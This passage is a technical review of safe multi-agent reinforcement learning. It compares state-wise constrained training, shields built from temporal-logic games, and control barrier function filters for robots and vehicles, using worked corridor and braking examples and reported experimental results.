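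At sampled steps that meet the condition, the agents learn to lower the task cost, and at the others they learn to reduce the breach. The algorithm uses no multiplier, but it doubles a weight on the safety updates halfway through training and again at three quarters. The agents need neither a model of their dynamics nor an existing policy that can do the task. But they need twice as much data, because the algorithm learns M from separate episodes in which the agents don't vary their actions at random. Learning M from the ordinary exploratory episodes worsened both safety and task cost.

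Replacing the learned barrier function M with the current clearance also lowered the safety rate. Clearance doesn't account for momentum, so two robots 3 metres apart may already be unable to stop in time.

DGPPO again used the same settings throughout, this time on seven simulated tasks with three agents. Among the methods with safety rates close to 100%, it had the lowest task cost. Any permitted share strictly between 0 and 1 worked about equally well, but a value of 1.2, which breaks the theory's condition, produced unsafe policies. The theory covers deterministic environments, and its guarantee applies only if the condition holds in all states, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge is hard to achieve with learning.

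### Safe policies from unsafe training

All three methods are designed to produce a final policy that satisfies a state-wise constraint. None of them checks an action before the agents execute it, so the agents may still collide while they learn. In the second section's ranking, these methods have the strict constraint of the bottom row, but any guarantee applies only to the end of training, as in the top row.

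Def-MARL even trains on unsafe behaviour by design. Its random z is sometimes too low for any policy to be safe, and the agents then practise the equivalent of the straight line in the example. Zhang and colleagues plot the safety rate over training but don't count violations, and the same is true of the main results for DGPPO. The EPI paper counts violations only in test episodes, but it describes three moments from a training run of 30,000 episodes. At episode 1,000 the agents frequently entered states from which the critic predicted a violation, at episode 12,000 they did so for part of the trajectory, and at episode 23,000 they no longer did.

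By a rough calculation, the missing counts could be large. For two of its tasks, Def-MARL trained for 100,000 steps with 128 copies of the environment. If each step used one episode per copy, that makes 12.8 million episodes of almost four seconds, or about a year and a half of flight. Even if 99% of the agents had been safe from the first episode, a team of three would have produced about 384,000 cases of an agent breaking the constraint.

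## Shields: blocking unsafe joint actions while agents learn

A shield checks each action before the agents execute it and blocks or replaces any that could lead to a violation. Designers compute the shield before training starts, so it can protect the agents from their first step.

### From a safety rule to a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues build a shield from a rule, a model and a game. They write the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, where G means "always" and X means "at the next step". For a water tank that holds 100 litres, G(level < 100) means that the tank never overflows. A rule can also span several steps, such as requiring the inflow valve to stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each switch.

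The model lists the possible outcomes of each action, without their probabilities. An open valve adds between 1 and 2 litres per second, and consumers draw between 0 and 1. The model leaves out the energy use of the tank's heater because it doesn't affect safety, so the agent has to learn it by trial and error.

In this game, one player chooses the actions and the other chooses the worst outcome that the model allows. To solve the game, an algorithm starts with all states that satisfy the rule. It then removes any state where every available action could lead outside this set. These removals may leave other states without a safe action, so the algorithm repeats the step until there are no more states to remove. The remaining states form the winning region, from which the first player can follow the rule forever. The shield allows an action only if all its possible outcomes are in this region.

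In the tank example, the shield doesn't let the valve open when the level is above 93 litres, because once open it must stay open for three seconds and could add 6 litres while nothing flows out. The game has only 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

Every state in the winning region has at least one action that keeps the system in that region, so a safe action is always available, a property called recursive feasibility. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shields block no more than necessary, meaning that every blocked action could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model.

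### Two robots in a corridor

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) extended shields to several agents. In their example, two robots move along a row of six cells and can stop instantly, so the shield only has to block moves that end in an immediate collision.

A shield has to plan ahead when robots have momentum. Suppose two robots face each other in a corridor. A standing robot can wait, or it can start, which moves it one cell forward and leaves it rolling. A rolling robot can keep rolling or brake, but either way it moves one more cell. The table shows what the shield allows when both robots are standing.

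| Free cells between the robots | Both wait | One starts | Both start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| 3 | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked: collision one step later |
| 2 | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked: collision one step later |
| 1 | Allowed | Blocked: collision one step later | Blocked: immediate collision |
| 0 | Allowed | Blocked: immediate collision | Blocked: immediate collision |

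With three free cells between them, both robots can start moving without colliding. But they are then rolling towards each other with one free cell left, and both have to enter it on the next step. The algorithm removes this state from the winning region in its first round, so the shield blocks the joint action that leads to it.

Either robot can safely start from this position if the other waits. A shield that checks only one robot's action can't determine whether starting is safe unless it is also given the other robot's allowed actions.

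### One central shield

A central shield receives every agent's position and proposed action at each step. If the joint action is unsafe, the shield of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues replaces it with a safe one that changes as few agents' actions as possible, and penalizes the agents whose actions it changed. In the six-cell example, if one robot stays and its neighbour tries to move into its cell, the shield makes both stay and penalizes only the neighbour. If the model is correct, no violation can occur, even during training.

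ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested the central shield with two agents on four grid maps. It prevented all collisions during learning. In the evaluation after 1,000 training episodes, agents using the same learning algorithm without a shield still averaged between 0.2 and 0.9 collisions, depending on the map. The shielded agents also earned more reward on three of the four maps.

Computing a central shield for more than two agents wasn't feasible on these maps. On a grid of 100 cells, two robots have 10,000 joint positions, three have a million, and four have 100 million. With five actions per robot, the algorithm has to check 250,000 combinations of position and action for two robots and 62.5 billion for four. Including the robots' speeds and directions adds more combinations.

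A coarser model has fewer states. If the shield only has to prevent collisions between two robots, it can track their relative position, which has 361 possible values on a 10 × 10 grid, instead of all 10,000 pairs of positions. But each additional robot still multiplies the number of states.

### Shields for parts of the map

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues addressed this growth by dividing the map among several smaller shields, called factored shields. On the grid maps, each shield covers a block of 3 × 3 cells and checks only the agents in it. Even four robots in one block have at most 6,561 joint positions. An agent may cross into another block only if its current shield lets it leave and the new one lets it enter. Otherwise, it takes a default safe action, such as staying where it is.

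The shields give the same guarantee as a central shield, but they have to coordinate at every border crossing, and the default action must always be available. A robot rolling down the corridor can't stop instantly, so the shields would have to reserve room for it to brake in case the other shield blocks the crossing.

In two tasks with four agents each, unshielded agents had about 207 and 14,419 collisions over 20,000 training episodes, while agents with factored shields had none. In the task with 14,419 collisions, however, the unshielded agents earned more reward. Border crossings also slowed the robots down. On the four grid maps with two agents, they needed 4 to 17% more steps to reach their targets with factored shields than with a central one.

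Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trace such delays to missing information. A shield may stop a robot from leaving its area because it has no information about whether the cell across the border will be free. Their dynamic shields follow the agents instead of covering fixed parts of the map. When agents come close, their shields merge and check their actions together, then split when the agents separate. Agents in a group must share their states and intended actions. If the whole team gathers in one place, the method reverts to a single central shield.

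Xiao and colleagues solve the game for only the next k steps so that they can compute new shields while the agents are moving. They present a proof of safety at every step, but Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, object that a limited lookahead doesn't guarantee lasting safety. The corridor example supports their objection. With three free cells and k = 1, the shield lets both robots start because it finds no collision on the next step, but they then can't avoid one. With k = 2, it blocks the move. Robots that take longer to brake need a larger k, so the guarantee holds only if k is large enough for the agents' dynamics.

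In grid worlds with four agents, both dynamic and factored shields prevented all collisions during training, and the agents with dynamic shields reached their targets in fewer steps. Xiao and colleagues also tested teams of 4, 8 and 12 agents in a continuous space where the agents had momentum and could brake. Teams with dynamic shields had no collisions in tests, while in one of the two tasks, teams trained only with a collision penalty averaged 1.3, 10 and 38.2 collisions, respectively. A competing method based on control barrier functions also had no collisions. Teams with dynamic shields earned higher rewards than teams using that method, but in most cases the difference was small compared with the variation between runs.

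### Splitting a shield among agents that cannot communicate

All the shields described so far need agents or shields to exchange information before each joint action. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) shows how to split a central shield into one shield per agent, with no communication once the agents are running.

One algorithm for building a shield for each agent starts with one safe joint action in every situation, then tries to allow more actions for each agent in turn. It adds an action only if that action is safe with every combination of actions the other agents are already allowed to take. Each shield must also be able to determine its own next state from what its agent observes.

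In the corridor with three free cells, the algorithm might begin with both robots waiting. It can then allow the first robot to start, because the second has to wait. It can't also allow the second to start, because both might start at the same time, so the first robot has the right of way.

The same procedure would solve the crossing from the first section, because one robot's shield would let it go and the other's would make it wait. Even if both robots had learned to go every time, one would pass in every attempt and they would never collide. Without shields, the best shared policy under the 1% limit let one robot pass in only 18% of attempts.

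Melcer and colleagues prove that the separate shields enforce every rule the central shield did. They report 100% safety in their experiments and performance comparable to a central shield's. In grid worlds, including one with momentum, the shielded agents had no collisions during training or evaluation, while unshielded agents had thousands during training.

The method has two main limitations. It needs a finished central shield as input, so although the agents no longer have to communicate, the computation needed to build that shield still grows exponentially. The algorithm also chooses the right of way arbitrarily. If the team would do better with the second robot starting first, the agents can't learn this because the second robot's shield forbids it.

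The 2022 method requires every agent to observe the information that the shield uses. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) extends the approach to agents that observe different things. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also covers agents that each see only part of the environment.

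### Shields that rely on one another

Brorholt and colleagues compute a separate shield for each agent, using only what that agent observes, instead of a central shield. In their main example, ten cars drive in a line, and a learned policy controls every car except the one in front. Each of the other nine observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the distance between them. It must never hit the car ahead or fall 200 metres or more behind it.

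Most of these shields don't exist if each is computed in isolation, because a car can't prevent the car behind from crashing into it, and after such a crash it is too damaged to control its distance to the car ahead. Brorholt and colleagues solve this with assume-guarantee reasoning. The rear car's shield guarantees that the rear car will never hit the second car. The second car's shield is computed under that assumption and guarantees that the second car will never hit the third, and so on up the line. Each guarantee relies only on earlier ones, so the proof isn't circular.

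Together, the local shields enforce the rule for the whole line, and the cars don't need to communicate. Designers still have to find suitable guarantees by hand, which Brorholt and colleagues call an art.

Separate shields took far less time to compute than a central one. With a maximum distance of 200 metres, the central shield for only three cars was less than 3% complete when the computation was stopped after 12 hours. A single car's shield for the same range took 6.5 seconds, and all nine controlled cars in the longer line could use copies of it. When the maximum distance was reduced to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds.

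Brorholt and colleagues observed no violations when they evaluated the shielded policies. They scored each policy by adding up the distances between cars over 100 seconds, so a lower score means the cars stayed closer together. The best shielded policy scored 26,435. The best policy trained without a shield, using only a penalty for unsafe states, scored 16,854, but its cars drove very close together at the risk of a crash. Most other unshielded policies scored far worse, often above 100,000, mainly because of penalties for violations.

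### Letting agents learn who should give way

An order like the one in the line of cars doesn't suit every team. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) lets agents rely on each other. Each agent accepts an obligation, and together these obligations form a contract that implies the team's safety rule.

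Such mutual reliance can be unsound, because each agent's promise may hold only if the other's does. Adalat and colleagues therefore check the whole contract at once. They look for a set of states, with allowed actions for each agent, where every combination of allowed actions meets all the obligations and leads to a state in the set. If the team starts in one of these states, no agent can be the first to break its promise.

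Their example has the same structure as the corridor with three free cells. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, only the joint action (1, 1) is unsafe, and the team earns most when the first agent chooses 1 and the second chooses 0. If each agent may take only actions that are safe whatever the other does, both have to choose 0. If the second agent is obliged always to choose 0, the first may choose 1, and the team can earn the highest reward.

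The contract determines which agent gives way, so it affects how much reward the team can get. Adalat and colleagues prepare a library of contracts that have passed the safety check. During training, an algorithm tries different contracts and increasingly favours those that bring the team more reward. A poor contract reduces the team's reward but doesn't endanger the agents.

They prove that the best safe deterministic policy remains available if the library contains a contract that allows it. The agents need no central controller during training or afterwards, but the designers need a finite model that captures everything relevant to safety. This approach is much less arbitrary than the method of Melcer and colleagues if the library is good enough.

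### When no action is completely safe

The shields described so far treat every outcome in the model as possible, however unlikely. Suppose a robot's brakes fail in 1% of attempts, and each failure lets it roll one more cell. The brakes could fail any number of times in a row, so a robot in a finite corridor could never start towards another without some risk, and a strict shield would make both robots wait forever.

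A probabilistic shield instead limits the risk of each action. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer et al., 2024) describes shields that evaluate the risk of a selected action and replace the action if they classify it as unsafe. In the corridor, if one robot starts and then tries to brake while the other waits, the risk of a collision is 1% with two free cells and 0.01% with three. A shield with a limit of 0.1% would block the start with two free cells and allow it with three. These small risks add up over a training run, so limiting the risk of each action doesn't guarantee training without violations.

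### A shield is only as good as its model

The main objection to shields is that their guarantees depend on the model. Suppose the corridor floor is wet and a braking robot slides one cell farther than the model predicts. With two free cells between the robots, the shield still lets one robot start, and that robot crashes into the other.

Alshiekh and colleagues compute a shield by solving a game in which the controller wins whenever the environment departs from the model, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model.

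Alshiekh and colleagues accept that the main downside of their method is that it needs a model. They argue that this is unavoidable, because without one nobody could know which actions to forbid, as with the two switches in the second section. They add that the model was worth building in their experiments, because shielded agents performed at least as well as unshielded ones and often learned faster.

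The model a shield relies on may be wrong. Designers can make it more cautious by including more possible outcomes, such as longer braking distances on a wet floor. The shield then blocks more actions, and if the model includes too many outcomes, the agents may not be able to do their task.

The model used to build a shield can be much simpler than the environment. Melcer and colleagues' model describes how the robots' relative positions change and leaves out rewards and walls. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that low-resolution satellite images could be enough to build a shield for a team of rescue robots, although planning the robots' routes would require more detail.

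The experiments provide little evidence about what happens when the model is wrong, because the researchers usually built the shields from the known rules of the simulator in which they tested them. In their four-agent tasks, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues even restricted positions in a continuous space to steps of 0.1. The zero collision counts show that the shields work when their models fit, but not how often a model would fit real robots.

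Xiao and colleagues tested shields that relied on an imperfect model, a neural network that had learned to predict how the agents move. The safety rate, measured per time step, stayed above 90% with up to eight agents, whereas shields built from known dynamics had allowed no collisions. The agents could no longer brake in this experiment, so the model's errors may not explain the whole difference. But Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that such errors can undermine the guarantee.

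They trained the network on 300,000 runs in which the agents acted at random without a shield, so the agents could have collided while the training data was being collected. In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis go further and learn a shield without being given a model or a safety rule. Such a shield may become reliable later, but it can't protect agents from dangers that its data hasn't yet revealed.

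## Barrier functions: the smallest safe correction to each action

The shields in the previous section work with finite lists of positions and actions. Real robots and cars choose speeds and accelerations from a continuous range, so slowing down a little is often enough to stay safe. A control barrier function (CBF) lets us calculate how much they need to slow down.

### How fast the margin may shrink

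A barrier function h assigns every state a number that is zero or positive where the system is safe. (The state-wise methods above used the opposite sign.) For two robots that must stay at least 0.4 metres apart, h can be their distance minus 0.4 metres, which is their remaining margin. The barrier condition limits how fast this margin may shrink:

$$\frac{dh}{dt}\;\ge\;-\alpha h.$$

Suppose the designer sets the gain α to 2 per second and the robots are 1.0 metre apart. Their margin is 0.6 metres, so they may close at no more than 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 m/s. If each proposes to drive towards the other at 1 m/s, they would close at 2 m/s, so the filter cuts each robot's speed to 0.6 m/s. The table shows what happens if both keep proposing 1 m/s.

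| Distance | Margin | Permitted closing speed | Speed of each robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 m | 1.0 m | 2.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s (no correction) |
| 1.0 m | 0.6 m | 1.2 m/s | 0.6 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.2 m | 0.4 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.45 m | 0.05 m | 0.1 m/s | 0.05 m/s |

The permitted speed falls in proportion to the margin, so the margin approaches zero but never becomes negative.

### The quadratic program

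Many corrections would satisfy the condition. The filter could leave one robot at 1 m/s and slow the other to 0.2 m/s, or stop both. It picks the correction that changes the proposed actions least, by solving

$$\min_{u}\;\lVert u-u^{\text{prop}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h_c(x)\cdot u\;\ge\;-\alpha\,h_c(x)\ \text{ for every constraint } c.$$

Here $u^{\text{prop}}$ contains the velocities that all the robots propose, and $u$ contains the velocities they execute. The left side of each condition is the rate at which margin $h_c$ changes. This optimisation problem is a quadratic program (QP): it minimises a squared quantity under linear conditions. Standard software solves QPs quickly. In the example, slowing both robots by 0.4 m/s gives a squared change of 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32, whereas slowing only one by 0.8 m/s gives 0.64.

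*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) uses a central filter of this kind during training. If the robots control their velocities directly, the program always has a solution from a safe state, because standing still meets every condition. The guarantee also holds when the computer acts at intervals rather than continuously. Distance is a convex function of the robots' positions, so the margin after a step is never smaller than the linear forecast. With a gain of 2 and steps of 0.05 seconds, the margin shrinks by at most 10% per step.

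The number of conditions grows with the number of robot pairs, and 20 robots form 190 pairs. For 20 robots, Gadipudi and colleagues measured 16.9 milliseconds per solution, about a third of the time between consecutive actions.

The smallest correction can also leave the robots stuck. Two robots that drive straight at each other slow down until they stop face to face. Nothing in the program makes either robot go around the other, so the policy has to learn to do that.

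### Robots that cannot stop at once

The guarantee no longer holds when robots control their acceleration and their braking is limited. Suppose two robots approach each other at 2 m/s each and can brake at most at 6 m/s². Each needs 2²/(2 × 6) = 0.33 metres to stop, so together they need 0.67 metres. If their margin is 0.6 metres, no action can prevent a breach, although h is still positive.

The gain α determines whether a filter lets the robots get into this position. They close at 4 m/s, so the barrier condition doesn't slow them until the margin has fallen to 4/α. From then on, their closing speed has to fall along with the margin, and if both brake, they can reduce it at a rate of at most 12 m/s².

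| Gain | Margin at which the filter first slows them | Braking needed at that moment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per second | 2.0 m | 8 m/s² | They slow down in time |
| 5 per second | 0.8 m | 20 m/s² | The program has no solution, although full braking would still be enough |
| 10 per second | 0.4 m | 40 m/s² | A breach is unavoidable |

Lowering the gain does not work well at every speed. With a gain of 2, robots moving at 10 m/s each start slowing at a margin of 10 metres, but they need 16.7 metres to stop. A gain of 0.6 would be low enough for that speed, but two robots approaching each other at 0.5 m/s each would then start slowing at a margin of 1.7 metres, when they need only 4 centimetres. Xu and colleagues explain that stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, while the barrier condition allows the same share of the margin to be used up in one step at any speed.

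Acceleration changes the distance only through speed, so designers often apply the condition twice, first to the margin and then to $dh/dt+\alpha h$. This makes braking start earlier. But Gadipudi and colleagues note that robots can still reach states where no permitted acceleration satisfies the second condition, for example when a robot coasts towards an obstacle.

A function like this is only a candidate barrier function. It is valid if every safe state has a permitted action that meets the condition. Only a valid function gives the filter recursive feasibility, which a shield has inside its winning region. According to Xu and colleagues, no general method produces valid barrier functions for systems with limited controls, and many filters in use rely on candidates that haven't been proven valid.

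### Soft constraints when no safe correction exists

A filter still has to output something when its program has no solution. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues dealt with this in 2021 for a safety layer, an early type of filter that doesn't use a barrier function. It solves a similar quadratic program, but predicts each constraint value one step ahead with a learned linear formula:

$$c_j(x')\;\approx\;c_j(x)+g_j(x)\cdot a.$$

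Here $a$ is the joint action, and $g_j$ is a small neural network that estimates how strongly each part of the action changes constraint $j$. Dalal and colleagues (2018) introduced an earlier version for single agents, which assumed that only one constraint matters at a time and that a solution always exists. Neither assumption is realistic with several agents, because every agent limits the others.

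The soft version lets the action exceed each limit by an amount $\epsilon_j$, with a large penalty per unit of excess. In the second row of the table above, the strict program requires 20 m/s² of braking and has no solution, while a soft program returns the maximum of 12 m/s² and leaves the constraint partly violated. If the penalty per unit is higher than the largest Lagrange multiplier of the strict program, both programs give the same action whenever the strict one has a solution. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues didn't calculate this threshold and set the penalty to 1,000.

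They tested both versions under the harsh conditions described in the first section. The strict program had no solution at some point in 20.9% of episodes when agents could start in unsafe positions, and in 56.7% when there were random disturbances.

| Collisions in 8,000 training episodes | No filter | Strict program | Soft program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe starting positions | 174,000 | 27,000 | 4,000 |
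| Random disturbances | 195,000 | 112,000 | 4,000 |

So most of the safety layer's benefit under disturbances came from how it handled cases where the strict program had failed. In one of the two settings, with unsafe starts, the agents' average training reward was lower with the soft program (−136) than with the strict one (−84) or with no safety layer (−94). The paper's pseudocode also adds random exploration after the correction, so the agents execute actions that the safety layer hasn't checked.

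### Checking that every vehicle can still brake

Xu and colleagues' filter, the Backup-Horizon CBF, avoids states without a solution. Its backup policy is the joint braking manoeuvre from the second section, in which every vehicle brakes as hard as it can and steers along the middle of its own route.

1. It predicts where all the vehicles would go if they started the backup now, and records the smallest margin of each constraint along the way. This is the backup value B.
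2. It predicts where they would go if they executed a candidate action for one step and then started the backup.
3. It accepts the action only if the new backup value is at least (1 − λ) times the old one, where λ is between 0 and 1.
4. Among the acceptable actions, it looks for the one closest to what the policy proposed.

The two robots closing at 4 m/s need 0.67 metres to stop, so a margin of 1.2 metres gives a backup value of 0.53, ignoring small discrete-time effects. If they keep their speed for 0.1 seconds, the margin falls to 0.8 metres and the backup value to 0.13. With λ = 1, the filter accepts this because the value is still positive. With λ = 0.5, it requires at least 0.27, so the robots have to slow down a little. At a margin of 1.0 metre, keeping their speed would give a backup value of −0.07, so the filter rejects it for every λ. The robots therefore never reach the hopeless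 state of closing at 4 m/s with a margin of 0.6 metres.

If the backup value is zero or positive, braking now is acceptable, because the filter has already predicted the rest of the braking manoeuvre and found it safe. Any other action the filter accepts also leads to a state whose backup value is zero or positive, where braking is again acceptable. The filter is therefore recursively feasible. The argument for DGPPO is similar, but DGPPO estimates the smallest future clearance with a neural network, whereas this filter calculates it for a fixed manoeuvre.

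The prediction only needs to run until the vehicle stops, because a stationary vehicle with enough clearance stays safe. At 50 km/h, with braking at 6 m/s² and steps of 0.1 seconds, a horizon of 26 steps is enough.

The acceptable actions don't form a simple shape, so an ordinary quadratic program can only approximate the problem. The filter therefore checks the program's answer against the exact conditions. If the answer fails, the filter adds the violated conditions to the program and solves it again, up to three times. If the answer still fails, the filter switches the vehicles concerned to the backup, which always satisfies the conditions.

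### Splitting a condition between two vehicles

A central filter needs every vehicle's proposed action before any vehicle can move. To let each vehicle compute its own control, designers split the safety condition for each pair of vehicles into two conditions, one per vehicle. The pair is safe if both vehicles satisfy their conditions.

The obvious way to split the permitted 1.2 m/s between the two robots 1.0 metre apart is to give each half. This is safe but less flexible than a central filter. If one robot proposes 1 m/s and the other 0.2 m/s, a central filter changes neither speed, while the even split slows the faster robot to 0.6 m/s. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2017) divided the condition in proportion to how hard each robot can accelerate. Cai and colleagues (2021) brought decentralized barrier functions into multi-agent reinforcement learning. Gadipudi and colleagues point out that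 these filters need no central calculation but must keep running after training.

In continuous time, the split is exact because the margin's rate of change is the sum of one term per robot. Over a finite step, it can fail. Suppose the backup would leave two robots 1 metre apart on an east-west line. Instead, each ends up 0.6 metres north of its backup position and 0.2 metres towards the other robot. Each is still 1 metre from the other's backup position (since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1), so a check against those positions would show that neither has used any of the margin, even though the robots are now only 0.6 metres apart.

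Xu and colleagues close this gap by measuring both movements along one direction, fixed in advance from the two backup predictions. In the example, that direction is the east–west line, and each robot moves 0.2 metres along it. If the pair's budget is 0.3 metres, split equally, both robots exceed their 0.15-metre limits. The proof holds for any two shares that add up to 1, so the designers can choose them for efficiency, and they give more to the vehicle that approaches the other. For two 4.6-metre-long cars in the same lane with their centres 10 metres apart, the rear car gets 76% of the budget, because the front car is driving away and couldn't use a half share.

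Each vehicle then solves its own small problem using one broadcast of states and routes per step, and considers only vehicles it could reach before both have stopped. But the filter rejects some safe combinations in which one vehicle uses more than its share and the other less.

This guarantee assumes an exact model, a safe start, and cooperating vehicles with reliable communication (see the second section). Any vehicle that joins later must also keep the joint braking manoeuvre safe. Small departures from these assumptions can matter. If a wet road reduced braking deceleration from 6 to 4 m/s², a car at 50 km/h would need 24 metres to stop instead of 16. Delayed messages are a risk because the required clearance between vehicles is only 10 centimetres, which a car at 50 km/h covers in 7 milliseconds.

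Xu and colleagues tested the filter only in simulations that met these assumptions. "Filtering during training compared with filtering after it" covers the results.

### Safe with each neighbour, unsafe with both

With more than two agents, there may be no action that keeps every pair safe, even if each pair could avoid a collision on its own. Suppose a drone flies between two others that are closing in from the left and right and can no longer turn away. It can escape the left one by moving right and the right one by moving left, but it can't do both. Control theorists call a region of such states a leaky corner (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025, *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*). Redoing the safety calculation for all the agents together would reveal leaky corners, but that calculation is too large for more than a few agents.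 Finding them without it is an open problem.

The Backup-Horizon CBF has no such conflicts because one joint manoeuvre, braking to a standstill, satisfies all the conditions at once. However, it rules out states from which the vehicles could escape only by swerving, and it works only for vehicles that can stop, which excludes aeroplanes in flight.

Choi and colleagues divide the problem into three layers instead:

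- A learned policy steers each agent so that it rarely comes close to several others at once. Training discourages agents from entering one another's potential conflict range, and doesn't penalize collisions directly.
- If an agent does come close to several others, a second component selects the neighbour that needs the most urgent response.
- A barrier-function filter then corrects the agent's action for that neighbour.

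Collision-avoidance systems on airliners are similarly designed for conflicts involving no more than two aircraft, and flight planning normally prevents larger ones.

The filter in the last layer uses a barrier function calculated from the drones' dynamics, so its guarantee for a single pair is rigorous. For three or more agents, safety depends on how well the policy has learned to avoid crowding, which an untrained policy hasn't yet learned to do. Choi and colleagues also found that a strict filter can keep agents from exploring enough to learn a good policy, so they apply it during training according to a curriculum. Any stage of the curriculum that weakened the filter would reduce protection. They report that the layers greatly reduced conflicts with little increase in travel time or distance, on Crazyflie drones and in simulations of dense air-taxi traffic.

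### Learned barriers and a claim of zero violations

Designing a barrier function by hand is hard when the dynamics are complicated, so several groups train a neural network to act as one. Graph barrier functions apply the same network to each agent and its neighbours. Xu and colleagues note that these functions scale to more than a thousand agents but nobody has verified them.

Verifying a learned barrier would mean proving that the barrier condition can be met in every safe state. Training only pushes the network towards meeting it in sampled states, and a robot can reach infinitely many others. Choi and colleagues add that the training problem is non-convex, so training is not guaranteed to produce a function that satisfies the condition. A learned barrier can therefore work well in tests and still fail in a rare configuration.

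In the AAMAS extended abstract *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Through Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) make the much stronger claim that their method achieves zero violations in theory and consistently in experiments. The method first trains a policy with MAPPO and freezes it. It then trains a graph network to output a correction, which the agents add to the frozen policy's action. This training penalizes every deviation from the solutions of a quadratic program and every violation of the barrier condition.

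The results don't support the claim. The agents had to spread out over a set of landmarks without colliding or leaving the area.

| Method | Violation rate | Landmarks reached |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, no constraints | 31.2% | 84.8% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 8.4% | 80.9% |
| Deng and colleagues | 3.3% | 82.9% |
| MACPO | 2.3% | 72.7% |

A rate of 3.3% is a large improvement on MAPPO, with little loss in task performance, but it isn't zero and isn't lower than MACPO's. It is also unclear what the rate measures, because the paper defines it as 1 minus the share of landmarks reached, which would give 17% for the new method rather than 3.3%.

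The theoretical part of the claim has the same weakness as all learned barriers, because penalizing the network for breaking the barrier condition doesn't ensure that the network satisfies it. The method also doesn't protect agents during training. The original policy learns without safety constraints, and the correction network then learns from separate stores of safe and unsafe experience, so the agents have to produce some unsafe experience.

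### Staying on a surface instead of solving a program

*Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* replaces the quadratic program with a formula. For each constraint, it adds an artificial variable μ that must always equal the remaining margin. The combinations of state and μ that satisfy this equality form a surface called the constraint manifold, and agents on it are safe as long as μ isn't negative. The method lets μ change only at a rate α(μ)·w, where w is an artificial control and α(0) = 0, so μ can't cross zero. For example, if α(μ) = 2μ and |w| ≤ 1, the margin can shrink no faster than 2μ per second, which is the barrier condition with a gain of 2.

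The controller adds three terms. The first cancels the effect of everything the agent doesn't control, such as its neighbours' movements. The second pulls the agent back to the surface after numerical errors. The third is the part of the proposed action that runs along the surface. Near an obstacle, this part is mainly sideways movement, while far from it, it includes most of the proposed action.

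The required distance includes the braking distance that the simple barrier condition left out. This is v²/(2a), where v is the closing speed and a the combined braking deceleration, which gives 4²/(2 × 12) = 0.67 metres for the two robots above. However, the proof assumes, without showing, that a permitted control always exists (recursive feasibility). The agents also appear to need more information than the proof assumes they have, because the braking distance changes with the neighbour's acceleration and they are assumed to observe only their neighbours' positions and velocities.

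The formula also assumes a limit on how many constraints are active at once. An agent moving in a plane controls two directions, so it can satisfy at most two active constraints exactly. If a third becomes active, the formula returns a compromise that may satisfy none of them exactly. Each agent in the experiments tracked its three nearest neighbours or obstacles, so three constraints could be active at once. The paper lists this as one reason for the remaining violations, which stayed below 2% throughout training.

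The policy's only task is to set a short-range target for each agent every eight steps. To separate the policy's contribution from the controller's, the paper tests three versions in six simulated environments. It measures safety as the share of agents that stay safe for a whole episode, and success as the share that also reach the goal.

| Version | Safety | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Driving straight to the goal, no filter | 32 to 74% | 32 to 74% |
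| Driving straight to the goal, with the controller | 97 to 99.6% | 43 to 95% |
| Learned targets, with the controller | 98.6 to 99.9% | 65 to 99% |

The controller provided nearly all the safety and was active from the first training episode. Learning mostly raised the success rate, for instance from 43% to 94% in one of the drone environments, where agents without learned targets often got stuck.

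The formula also saves a lot of computing time. Training took 8 to 10 hours on one graphics processor. Solving a quadratic program at every step instead would have taken more than five days, estimated from a measured speed of 0.4 training iterations per second, against 5.9 with the formula. Part of the gap may be due to the implementation, since Xu and colleagues solved the small quadratic programs of their decentralized filter in at most 0.2 milliseconds per step.

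## What agents learn when a filter corrects them

A safety filter in the training loop prevents collisions, but it also keeps agents from learning which of their proposed actions were dangerous. Suppose two robots are 1.0 metre apart and the filter lets each approach the other at up to 0.6 m/s. Whether a robot proposes 0.8, 1.0 or 1.5 m/s, it drives at 0.6 m/s, reaches the same position and earns the same reward, so its experience gives it no reason to propose 0.6 rather than 1.5. If a designer later removes the filter, a robot that proposes 1.5 m/s will drive at that speed and may hit the other robot.

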